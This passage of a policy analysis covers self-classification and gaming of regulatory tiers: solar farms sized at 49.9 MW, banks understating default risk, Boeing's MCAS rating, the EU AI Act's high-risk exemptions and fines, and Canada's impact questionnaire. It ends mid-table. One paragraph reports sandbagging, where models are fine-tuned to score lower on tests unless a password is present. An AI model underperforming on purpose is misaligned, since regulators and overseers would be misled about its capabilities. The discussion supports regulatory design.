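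English planning law contained a step of this kind until the end of 2025. A developer could get permission for a solar farm of up to 50 megawatts (MW) from the local council. Larger farms had to go through the national process for major infrastructure, which pv magazine's *UK planning reform targets solar development dead zone* (2024) describes as more complex and expensive. Solar Energy UK, the industry's trade body, counted 174 solar farms in England built or planned at 49.9 MW and none proposed between 50 and 99.9 MW in *Solar industry welcomes English planning reforms* (2024). The trade body made this count itself and has an interest in lighter planning rules. Still, although economics or grid connections might favour a standard size, they are unlikely to favour one exactly 0.1 MW below a legal threshold.

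Farms can cluster just below the 50 MW threshold without any developer being dishonest. A developer with room for 70 MW can choose to build 49.9 MW, and the smaller farm then belongs in the lighter tier, but about 20 MW of possible capacity goes unbuilt. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that the government acknowledged this constraint on mid-sized projects when it raised the threshold. According to Frankham's *6 months on* (2026), the new threshold of 100 MW took effect on 31 December 2025. If the old threshold caused the clustering, farms should now start to appear between 50 and 99.9 MW, with a new cluster just below 100 MW.

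Some farms may have been under 50 MW only on paper. In the Planning Inspectorate's *Advice to Newark and Sherwood District Council* (2022), the council described applications for two 49.9 MW farms on adjacent sites, from different companies with the same address, agent and landowner. In another enquiry to the Planning Inspectorate, someone doubted a stated capacity of 49 MW because the farm would have 205,656 panels, which would reach 50 MW if each were rated at only about 243 watts. The enquirer asked whether capacity means what the panels can produce or what the substation can pass to the grid. If only the substation counts, a developer can add panels without changing the official figure. These enquiries raise suspicions but don't establish that a developer broke the rules.

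### Lawful ways into a lighter tier

A developer can often reduce its review burden without stating anything false. Yew and colleagues use the term "avoision", a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion", for conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They group the ways a company could do this under the EU AI Act by whether it escapes the law's scope, claims an exemption or gets into a category with lighter requirements.

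The hiring company could try to avoid the Act by adding nominal human sign-off. Its tool would still pick the applicants to reject, but a recruiter would click "approve" each time. A system must have some autonomy to count as an AI system under the Act, and Yew and colleagues think a company could argue that a system that only advises people has none. Courts may reject that argument. The sign-off would do little to protect applicants, because people tend to rely too much on AI advice, and a recruiter who approves 500 rejections an hour spends about seven seconds on each.

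The company could also hide the AI behind ordinary software. For example, a model could score every applicant in advance, and a conventional search program could then look up the scores. Yew and colleagues call this "reverse AI-washing" because companies more often exaggerate how much AI their products contain.

Developers can also use the exemptions for research and open-source software to avoid regulation. A company could build a hiring model as a research project, knowing that some of the work would probably end up in a product. It could release a model under an open licence when almost nobody else can afford to run it. Yew and colleagues point out that both practices can defeat the exemptions' purpose of spreading knowledge and helping smaller competitors. The Act also exempts some systems in high-risk areas if their developers judge that they pose no significant risk.

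A company can obey the law and still aim for a lighter category. The hiring company could state its tool's purpose narrowly, as a way to "organise applications", even if it knows that retail chains use it to reject people. This lowers the apparent risk and reduces how much the company has to test. It can also shift legal duties to customers, because a customer that changes a system's intended purpose may take on the provider's obligations. A broad description can also help a company avoid scrutiny. A company that sells an AI product to schools could avoid the stricter rules for education systems by presenting it as a general-purpose model with education as one of many uses.

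Splitting a system into parts is harder to place in this scheme because it can affect both scope and category. The hiring company could sell one program that reads applications, another that scores them and a third that sorts the list, and argue that none of them decides anything. Yew and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for video search, in which several AI models outside the EU label a video, a simple rule-based program merges the labels, and only the merged label reaches users in the EU.

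AI companies usually want high test scores, but when the tier depends on tests, a company that wants a lighter tier has a reason to pick ones on which its model looks weak. It could also train the model to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models so that a password in the prompt changed their scores on a test. A related tactic is to keep training compute just under a limit.

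When Yew and colleagues wrote, little of this had been documented under the AI Act. They based their predictions on incentives and on similar behaviour under other laws. The table compares each prediction with the nearest case, and most of the cases come from their article.

| Method | Status under the AI Act | Nearest case elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the technique to escape a definition | Predicted | Seed producers used radiation and chemicals to alter crops after the EU began regulating genetic modification |
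| Nominal human sign-off | Predicted | Legal scholars argue that a clinician's review can take US medical software outside device rules |
| Research exemption | Predicted | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research |
| Choosing a lighter category | Predicted | Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under US environmental rules |
| Passing duties to a customer | Predicted | Microsoft argued that schools were responsible for telling students about their data |
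| Splitting | Predicted | A council queried two adjacent 49.9 MW solar farms |
| Flattering or rigged tests | Predicted, and shown to be feasible in experiments | Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that cut emissions during tests |

The cases show that companies and governments respond to rules this way, but not how often AI developers will. Volkswagen's conduct was illegal, so it is a better example of the technique than of avoision. In one example from the hiring industry, Yew and colleagues report that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed that AI laws apply only where AI is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. Workday is lobbying openly, but its proposal would let companies argue that a tool which merely combines signals for a recruiter is out of scope.

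### When a bank's own estimate sets its costs

Banking offers much better measurements, because regulators have for years let large banks estimate their own risk, and the actual losses eventually become known. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which can absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules of 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

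*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied how this worked in Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the estimates for some of a bank's loans affected its capital requirement while the estimates for others did not. Banks had to report both sets of estimates.

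Two banks might lend to the same firm in the same year, with the estimate of the firm's chance of default affecting the capital requirement at only one of them. Both banks are estimating the same probability, since a default on one loan normally counts as a default on all. Yet the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. Correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

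Banks understated default risk proportionally far more for apparently safe borrowers. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. In the quarter with the highest estimates, actual defaults were only 1.2 times the reported figure. A small understatement saves the most capital at the low end, where the capital formula is steepest. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have required €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76% on the unsecured part of these loans. Required capital rose smoothly with the estimate here, so removing the step from a schedule does not remove the incentive to understate.

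The same banks' estimates did not have this downward bias when the estimates had no effect on capital, which suggests that the bias was not just honest error during the financial crisis (the study covers 2008 to 2012). Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower estimates for the same firm in the same year. They charged higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The evidence on interest is weaker, because the researchers had to infer the rates and could do so for only a small subset of loans.

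Behn and colleagues also consider a more innocent explanation. If several banks make honest but noisy estimates, the most optimistic one may offer the best terms and win the loan. Its estimate is the one recorded, so the recorded estimates end up too low even though no bank deliberately lowered them. Behn and colleagues accept that this may also have happened, but think it fits badly with the higher interest rates. Something similar could happen with AI if employers prefer hiring tools in lighter tiers, which come with fewer duties. Developers who happened to guess low would then get more customers.

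The problem was worst among new loans. Supervisors might have noticed if the banks had simply cut the estimates on their existing loans. In 2010, estimates fell short of actual default rates by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. A model can produce a low estimate without anyone altering it, for instance if loan officers leave out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a firm's management.

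### Understating when money is tight

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, examined how much trading risk banks reported. A bank reports a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Each day with a larger loss is a breach, and a bank that reports accurately should average about 0.63 breaches a quarter. A bank that takes more risk should report a larger figure, so its expected number of breaches stays the same. Extra breaches mean the reported figure was too low.

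The study covered 16 large banks from 2002 to 2013, with 497 quarterly observations. Breaches averaged 0.54 a quarter, close to the expected number. But when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between banks and for events that affected all of them in a given quarter, so the result would not be explained by a bank always being bad at modelling or by a market crash that surprised everyone.

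A bank's model might still have deteriorated at the same time as its capital, particularly in the crisis of 2007–9. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks on either side of a threshold in the penalties. A bank with up to four breaches in a year stays in the regulator's green zone, while a fifth puts it in the yellow zone, where it faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A bank that has just crossed the threshold already faces much of this penalty, so it has less to lose from another breach. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. It seems unlikely that the quality of a model would change so sharply between the fourth breach and the fifth.

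This result fits the formula for when understating risk is profitable. A bank short of capital saves a lot by reporting less risk today, and the penalty comes later, when capital may be cheaper. Begley and colleagues also found that low capital was more strongly linked to under-reporting when the whole financial system was under stress, so the reports were least informative when regulators most needed them. An AI start-up about to run out of money is in a similar position to an undercapitalised bank, so its impact estimate may be the least informative to a regulator.

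### When someone else reports the same fact

An estimate is harder to distort when the regulator can compare it with another source. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, tested this in Denmark with a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers, half of whom they randomly selected for a thorough audit. The auditors found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported.

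People who have a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, might be less honest than employees. The second stage of the experiment helps with this objection. The following year, the researchers sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen filers in both groups. Both the earlier audits and the letters changed how much self-reported income people declared, but had no effect on the income that third parties reported. The threat of an audit could make a difference only where people had room to cheat. If they misstated third-party-reported income, their return would already have conflicted with the employer's figure, so p was close to 1.

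Kleven and colleagues also found that higher tax rates increased evasion, but the effect was small compared with legal avoidance. If AI developers behave similarly, the lawful methods that Yew and colleagues describe may be a bigger problem for regulators than false answers.

Third parties can confirm some facts about an AI system. The retail chain knows whether its recruiters read the applications, and the firm that rents out the language model can count how often the hiring tool uses it. But nobody independently reports how much harm the tool will do. Claims about expected harm in the questionnaire are therefore harder to check than claims about the number of users, much as income from cash jobs is harder to check than wages.

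### A rating left behind by the design

In aviation, a manufacturer's hazard ratings help determine how much analysis and backup a system needs. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". US guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure must happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and it must not be possible for a single fault to cause one.

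In the original design, MCAS could move the horizontal stabilizer, part of the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees each time it activated. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but the rating stayed at "major". The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing the change. A single faulty sensor could still set MCAS off repeatedly. This happened on two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

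Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unintended activation. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the simulator tests supporting the rating had not included a false sensor reading, which would also have set off other cockpit alerts. Developers can make an assumption like this sincerely, but the larger limit was a good reason for Boeing to test the assumption again.

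Boeing also had a motive to make MCAS look like a small change. Minutes of a 2013 meeting, later published by a House committee, record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. The deception concerned pilot training, not the hazard rating. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him. Even with internal messages and a criminal trial to draw on, it is hard to tell how much of the low rating was due to concealment and how much to a failure to reassess the system.

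The hiring tool's score went out of date in a similar way when the retail chain began rejecting applicants automatically. The developer has to notice such a change and volunteer for a heavier review, but it can save money by doing neither.

### Lying, optimism and confusion

A regulator can use the pattern of errors to help work out why scores are too low. Confused developers err in both directions. Optimistic developers report low figures whether or not those figures are near a cut-off. Developers who understate on purpose do it most where a small change saves them the most, as the German banks did with their apparently safest borrowers.

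To check whether developers are understating risk to stay below a cut-off, the regulator can count the systems on each side of it. Suppose 20 systems have scores within five points of the cut-off, and each is equally likely to fall on either side. Fifteen or more would fall below it by chance only about 2% of the time. In practice, low-impact systems are more common than high-impact ones, so the regulator should expect somewhat more below the cut-off and check how quickly the numbers fall elsewhere on the scale. Even a clear cluster just below the cut-off might consist of systems that developers had made safer. The count also leaves out companies that never filed a score because they claimed the law didn't apply to them.

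Better evidence comes from estimates that have no consequences for those making them. The German study was convincing largely because the same banks also had to report estimates that did not affect their capital requirements. An AI regulator could collect impact scores for a year before using them to assign tiers, then see whether scores for similar systems dropped once tiers depended on them. This would work less well if developers expected the regulator to hold them to their early answers.

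What a developer tells other people can also help show whether it believes its own estimate, as interest rates did for the banks. If the hiring company promises in its brochure to end manual screening but says in its questionnaire that a recruiter reads every application, one of the two statements is wrong. If its internal forecasts, insurance cover and complaints budget all match the low estimate, it probably believes the estimate.

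Most of these comparisons show that incentives affect estimates, but not that anyone lied. Impact estimates involve many judgement calls, and a team under pressure can settle each one in its own favour while believing every answer. If the team halves its estimates of the probability of failure, the chance that a failure causes harm, and the severity of that harm, its final estimate will be an eighth of what it would have been. Each of those changes is smaller than the factor of four by which an honest assessor might be off.

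A regulator can correct for a predictable bias when setting the tier, whether the bias comes from honest mistakes or lies, so the cause may not matter much there. It matters a great deal for the fine, because if the regulator fines honest mistakes as heavily as lies, a careful company has a reason to overstate its system's risk, and the regulator then does needless reviews.

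## Self-classification under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of an AI system, which the Act calls the "provider", decides whether the system is high-risk, and no authority has to agree before it goes on sale. A high-risk system needs risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a quality management system, among other things, while most other systems need little or nothing. German banks had a similar influence over their own regulatory burden when they estimated their own default risk, but supervisors could later compare those estimates with actual defaults. There is much less evidence to check a developer's classification against.

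The duties for high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. So no authority has penalised a provider for failing to meet them, and nobody knows how often providers will choose the wrong tier. The evidence consists of the law itself, draft guidance and a few studies of how people classify AI systems.

Under Article 6, the provider answers yes-or-no questions, mostly about what the system is for, instead of estimating harm in euros or giving a score out of 100. The number of people affected doesn't matter, so a ranking tool that a bakery uses twice a year belongs in the same tier as one that a retail chain uses on 100,000 applications. These questions leave less room for random error than a forecast of harm, at least in clear cases like the résumé-ranking tool on which the five experts agreed. But the answers depend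 on the provider's own description of the system's purpose.

### The product route

A system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU product law requires a third-party assessment. The relevant laws cover toys, lifts and medical devices, among others. None of them covers recruitment software, so the company with the ranking tool can move on to the next question. Other companies can find this step hard, and it was a common source of trouble in the questionnaire study by Schnitzer and colleagues.

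The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Programs that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar ends do not count. Legislators changed the definition because the old one left providers unsure and could cover systems that posed no safety risk, leading to needless reviews.

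A lift manufacturer might add an AI program that sends lifts to busy floors and state that its purpose is to shorten waits. That stated purpose keeps the program out of the high-risk tier only if a fault in it could not hurt anyone, because the amended Article 6 still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An engineer can examine the lift to check whether a fault could move it with its doors open. If so, the program is a safety component, whatever purpose the manufacturer stated.

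Slower kinds of harm are easier to dispute. If the program wrongly predicts when cables need replacing, the accident may come a year later, after a missed inspection. The manufacturer could then argue that the failure was the inspector's rather than the program's.

Even a high-risk product does not always get an outside assessor. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Union's amendment confirms that a manufacturer keeps this option when it adds high-risk AI to a product, if it also follows standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Most of those standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's October 2026 timeline lists one, on quality management, and records that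 the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

### The list of high-risk uses

An AI system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses on the list count, so a system is not high-risk merely because it has to do with employment. The list includes recruitment and selection, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, so it covers the ranking tool.

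The list also limits what an honest provider can get wrong. The company does not have to work out how harmful it is to reject a suitable applicant, because legislators have already judged recruitment systems to be risky. But a harmful use missing from the list stays outside the tier, however careful its provider is. Only the Commission can add such a use without a new law. It must review the list every year, and any use it adds must meet conditions set in the Act.

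A provider that answers "yes" still does most of the checking itself. According to the European Union's 2026 amendment, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III use in which accredited assessors have a role. In the heavy tier, the ranking company would therefore have many more duties for its hiring tool, but it would test the tool, compile the documentation and declare compliance itself, with no outside assessment before release.

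### The Article 6(3) exemption

A system on the list can still avoid the high-risk tier if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions or departures from those patterns, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The idea behind these exceptions is that such a system does not materially influence the decision.

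The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Narrow procedural tasks include changing a document's format, finding duplicates and sorting files into fixed categories. One of the Commission's examples is a system that sorts school applications by the grade applied for. A recruiter's tool could sort applications by vacancy in the same way. If it also scores them or labels them "useful" and "less useful", it no longer qualifies as performing a narrow procedural task, because it evaluates the applications.

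The condition about finished work requires a person to have reached a result first. A tool may then clarify the result or point out contradictions, but it may not propose a materially different one. For example, it could reword a recruiter's rejection letter but could not suggest inviting the applicant after all.

The rules are slightly looser for software that looks for patterns. It may compare a completed decision with earlier ones and flag an apparent discrepancy to a person, who may then change the decision after a proper review. The software must provide enough information about the discrepancy for a meaningful review. It must not derive criteria from past decisions and use them to propose a new assessment.

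Preparatory work has to come before the assessment and must not evaluate the case. A tool that shows a recruiter the relevant employment law would qualify because it gives the same general information for every applicant. The European Commission would not accept a specific recommendation about an applicant as preparatory, even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one or more of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Ranking applicants by how well they are likely to do the job is almost certainly profiling. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, and neither is assessing the risk of a shipment from its route and contents.

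The table applies the draft to several functions a hiring tool might have. Some results are inferences from the Commission's examples about schools, visas and public benefits.

| Function | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts applications by vacancy | Exempt | Fixed categories, with no judgement of applicants |
| Flags incomplete forms so that applicants can correct them | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
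| Rewords a recruiter's finished letter | Exempt | The decision stays the same |
| Shows the recruiter relevant employment law | Exempt | General information |
| Labels applications "useful" or "less useful" | High-risk | A judgement that affects the decision |
| Ranks applicants by expected performance | High-risk | Ranking and profiling |
| Compares past decisions and evaluates the recruiters who made them | High-risk | Profiling of the recruiters |

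The last row comes from the Commission's recruitment example. A system that checks whether recruiters follow company policy could qualify for the exemption for detecting patterns, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

Under the draft, a provider whose system meets a condition does not have to show separately that the system poses little risk, and the European Commission accepts that some risk may remain. The test is easier to apply as a result, but it can still put a system in the wrong tier. For example, a program that turns résumés into a standard form looks like a procedural tool, but if it drops foreign qualifications, recruiters may reject good applicants without knowing that anything is missing. The provider could still claim the exemption in good faith because it intended the program only to change the format. Conversely, a tool that ranks applicants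 for the bakery's two vacancies a year is subject to the full set of duties, even if its provider can show that it does little harm.

### How far a description can go

The intended purpose, which matters at nearly every step, is defined as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. If the ranking company writes in its manual that the tool "organises applications" but promises a shortlist of the best candidates in its brochure, the brochure counts too. An authority can compare the two documents without estimating the tool's impact.

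According to the European Commission, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will also include those uses. This position addresses providers that try to avoid high-risk classification by describing an education product as general-purpose.

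The draft addresses two other tactics that Yew and colleagues predicted. A recruiter's click on "approve" does not affect whether a use is on the list, because it does not change the system's purpose. It can only help to show that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. If a provider splits a system into several programs whose combined output materially influences a decision, the Commission would assess them as one system. The same applies to AI agents working together towards a high-risk purpose. Functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the decision remain eligible for the exemption.

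These answers would close several loopholes, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could also still largely rely on a narrow description of its system, as long as the description is consistent. If every document says that the ranking company's tool sorts applications by vacancy, and the tool can do little else, the company has a good case for its classification. But if the tool can also rank people and the sales staff mention this only by phone, an authority may never find the evidence.

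If the retail chain uses a tool meant for sorting applicants to reject them, it could take on the provider's duties itself. Under the European Union's amendment, the original company must then supply documentation, explain known failures and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a contract clause would not protect the company if it had classified the system wrongly, but it could leave the chain responsible for a system it knows little about.

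### From private file to public register

A company that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, but has to hand over the documentation only if a national authority asks for it. The company must also register itself and the system in an EU database under Article 49(2).

The original Act required an entry to include the system's name, purpose and market status, the countries where it was available, the condition claimed and a short summary of the grounds for claiming it. The EU's 2026 regulation removed the summary and the list of countries. An entry might now show only that a recruitment tool "organises applications" and performs a "narrow procedural task". An authority can still demand the full file, but a journalist or a rejected applicant has less information. A competitor who knows that the tool ranks people could still notice that the entry is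 wrong.

The register also omits some of the companies that an authority would most want to find. A company registers only if it accepts that its system is on the Annex III list and then claims an exemption. A company that says its system's purpose is not on the list, or that its software is not AI, has nothing to register. Spot checks based on the register could therefore reach an honest maker of a borderline tool but would miss a maker that stretches the definition further.

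Under Article 80, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system is high-risk, despite the provider's claimed exemption, evaluates the classification against the four conditions and the Commission's guidelines. If it concludes that the provider was wrong, it orders the provider to comply and can set a deadline. It must also inform the Commission and the other member states if people use the system outside the authority's country. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market.

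A provider also faces a fine if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements. Article 80 does not provide for a fine when a provider made an honest mistake and corrected it in time. An authority might still argue that the company broke the law by selling a high-risk system without meeting the requirements. But if authorities follow the distinction in Article 80, careful companies have little reason to overstate their systems' risk. However, a dishonest company can claim it was confused, and the draft's many borderline examples would make that claim believable.

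Public bodies other than the market surveillance authority can also suspect a problem. Under the 2026 amendment, a body that enforces equality law can ask the authority for documents about a hiring tool, and the authority must get them from the company if necessary. If rejected applicants have complained to the equality body, it could use those documents to check whether the tool does more than its maker says.

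Which authority supervises a hiring tool depends on who built the underlying model. The ranking company rents its model from a larger firm, so a national authority supervises it. If the larger firm sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the Commission's AI Office would be solely responsible for supervising that tool. The AI Office can inspect premises, question staff and order access to the system. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. Two identical hiring tools could therefore face quite different chances of detection.

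### How the exemption arose and what changed in 2026

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such exemption, so every system on the list would have been high-risk, including a program that only removed duplicate applications. In late 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed exempting systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision.

The European Parliament proposed a different safeguard in its version of June 2023. A listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk, but a provider that thought its system did not would have to notify an authority, which would then have three months to object. The final Act kept the exemption, added the four conditions, and replaced notification with the private file and the public register.

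Under the Parliament's version, providers would have had to notify officials of every claim that a system was not high-risk, and handling those claims would have taken considerable staff time. Under the final Act, officials have to seek out the claims themselves, and a claim stands unless they do. A compromise might have required notification only for uses where an undetected mistake would do the most harm.

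In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement for exempted systems as well. The EU's data protection authorities warned in a joint opinion of January 2026 that this would invite misuse of the exemption. Without registration, authorities would not have known which companies had claimed the exemption. The Parliament and the Council kept a simplified version of the requirement and explained in the final regulation that registration remained crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

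The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and by a year for products. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties were due to apply. The legislators blamed late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. If the duties had applied on time, companies in some countries might have had to classify their systems without an authority to check them.

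The postponement also gives companies another way to avoid the tier, because the high-risk duties do not apply to most systems already on the market when those duties begin. If the ranking company lawfully puts its tool on sale in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type of tool for years without meeting the duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A rival that launches an identical tool in January 2028 must comply in full. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

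This exception gives companies a reason to launch early and describe later updates as minor. It is not yet clear how the exception will apply to a tool built on a rented model. If the larger firm replaces the model with a much stronger one, the tool may start ranking people differently even though the ranking company has not changed its own code. The company would have to decide whether that is a significant change in design, and it would save money by deciding that it is not.

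The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not release a draft until 19 May. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, published by Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission extended the comment period to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version had not appeared by early December 2026. The narrow reading of the exemption could therefore still change before anyone has to rely on it.

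### What studies of classification have found

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. In 2023 the German organisation appliedAI assessed 106 business AI systems against the draft Act. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The true share of high-risk systems in that sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

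Such a large unclear group is a problem for any scheme that relies on self-classification. A company in that group could honestly argue for either tier, so a dishonest one could choose the lighter tier and give the same reasons. The final text and the draft guidelines have probably settled some of these cases since. The 106 systems were also not a random sample, so the 40% is weak evidence of how many companies across Europe will be unsure.

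A 2026 study by the appliedAI Institute covered 628 German start-ups. Of the 559 it could classify, 25.4%, or about 142, were high-risk. If none of the other 69 were high-risk, the share across all 628 would be 23%, and if all of them were, it would be 34%. All three figures are above the Commission's forecast.

The two figures are not quite comparable. The Commission predicted a share of applications, while the study counted start-ups, which may be unusually common in fields such as health and recruitment. The study also did not apply the Article 6(3) exemption. About 58 of the 142 high-risk start-ups, or 41%, would have to qualify for it to bring the 25.4% down to 15%. That seems high if the Commission's narrow reading of the exemption stands, since a start-up that only removes duplicates or reformats documents has little to sell. But nobody has published how many would qualify.

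Fewer studies have tested whether people choose the right tier. Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Tough Decisions?*, gave people a decision tree to help them classify example cases under the draft Act. The tree made classification much faster and considerably improved the accuracy of people without legal training. This suggests that some errors occur because the law is hard to read, and that a fairly simple tool can reduce them. But the example cases already described the system's purpose, which a real provider has to do itself.

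The questionnaire study by Schnitzer and colleagues came closer to real conditions because participants classified their own systems. Participants had difficulty when a system's purpose was broad or unfinished, which is a bad sign for a law that relies heavily on intended purpose. They were also able to consult a specialist, and a five-person start-up may not have that option.

None of these studies can show how classification will change once money depends on it. The German banks' estimates were biased downward only when they affected capital requirements. Studies from before December 2027 could at least serve as a baseline. If a similar group of start-ups reported in 2029 that 8% of their systems were high-risk, the register would show how much of the drop came from claimed exemptions. The rest could come from better products, clearer law, or companies quietly rewriting the descriptions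 of their systems.

### Whether the fines are large enough

The earlier formula, S / (F + S), roughly estimates how often authorities would have to catch dishonest providers, where S is the cost of the heavy tier and F is the fine. Article 99 caps fines for breaches of a provider's high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones.

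The European Union's 2026 amendment did not change these amounts but extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that are too large to count as small businesses but have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. The table assumes that complying costs every company €300,000 and that an authority always imposes the maximum.

| Company's annual turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed to deter |
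|---|---|---|
| €5 million (small) | €150,000 | 67% |
| €30 million (medium-sized) | €900,000 | 25% |
| €100 million (small mid-cap) | €3 million | 9% |
| €400 million (large) | €15 million | 2% |
| €2 billion (large) | €60 million | 0.5% |

An authority could deter the company with €400 million in turnover by catching one false classification in 50, but it would have to catch two in three to deter the smallest company. An authority is unlikely to examine two-thirds of the AI tools that small firms sell, and even less likely to classify them all correctly. The amendment raised the chance of detection needed to deter the company with €100 million in turnover from 2% to 9%, because it lowered that company's maximum fine from the €15 million that a large company faces.

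In practice the chance of detection needs to be higher, because fines will usually be below the maximum. Authorities must take account of a small company's economic viability, and under Article 80 they can fine a provider only if they establish that it meant to avoid the rules or if it misses the deadline for complying. If they can prove intent in only one case in ten, the average fine for a company they catch is a tenth of the maximum. The chance of detection needed then rises from 2% to 17% for the company with €400 million in turnover, and from 67% to 95% for the smallest one.

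A company that gives an authority a false or misleading file on request risks a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is lower for smaller companies. For the smallest company in the table, that adds at most €50,000. The fine for failing to register an exempted system may be even smaller. The €15 million maximum covers failure to register high-risk systems but not exempted ones, so the penalty depends on national law. The AI Office has a broader power to fine, because the 2026 amendment lets it fine the companies it supervises for any breach of the Act.

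Losing the right to sell may worry a small company more than the fine. If an order to stop selling the tool cost it €1 million in lost business, on top of the €150,000 maximum fine, the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall from 67% to 21%. An authority can issue such an order even where it cannot prove intent, but only if the company fails to correct the problem in time.

Cheaper compliance would also help. The 2026 amendment lets small companies and small mid-caps use a simplified form for technical documentation, and extends lighter quality management rules to more small companies. If such measures cut the smallest company's cost from €300,000 to €100,000, the required chance of detection would fall from 67% to 40%, which is still more than an authority with few inspectors could achieve through spot checks.

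## Self-rating schemes for AI already in force

Canada has required its federal departments to rate their own automated decision systems since 2019, so its scheme has an operating record, which the EU AI Act's high-risk duties still lack. A department that wants to use such a system fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the resulting score places the system in one of four impact levels. If the system lands in a high level, the department spends more staff time and may have to postpone a project that its managers want, though it loses no sales.

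### How Canada turns answers into a level

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The raw risk score can reach 169 points. Questions about data account for up to 55 of these, questions about the system's impact for up to 52, and questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision for the other 62.

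The tool awards up to 77 mitigation points for precautions such as consulting outsiders, keeping an audit trail and offering an appeal. If a department earns at least 80% of them, which takes 62 points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. Below that threshold, the points have no effect on the score. For example, a system with a raw score of 45, or 27% of the maximum, belongs in Level II if it has 61 mitigation points. With 62, its score falls to about 38, or 23%, which puts it in Level I. One minor precaution can therefore lower a system's level even if it barely reduces the risk.

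The table shows the main requirements in the 2023 text of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Peer review | Human involvement | Approval |
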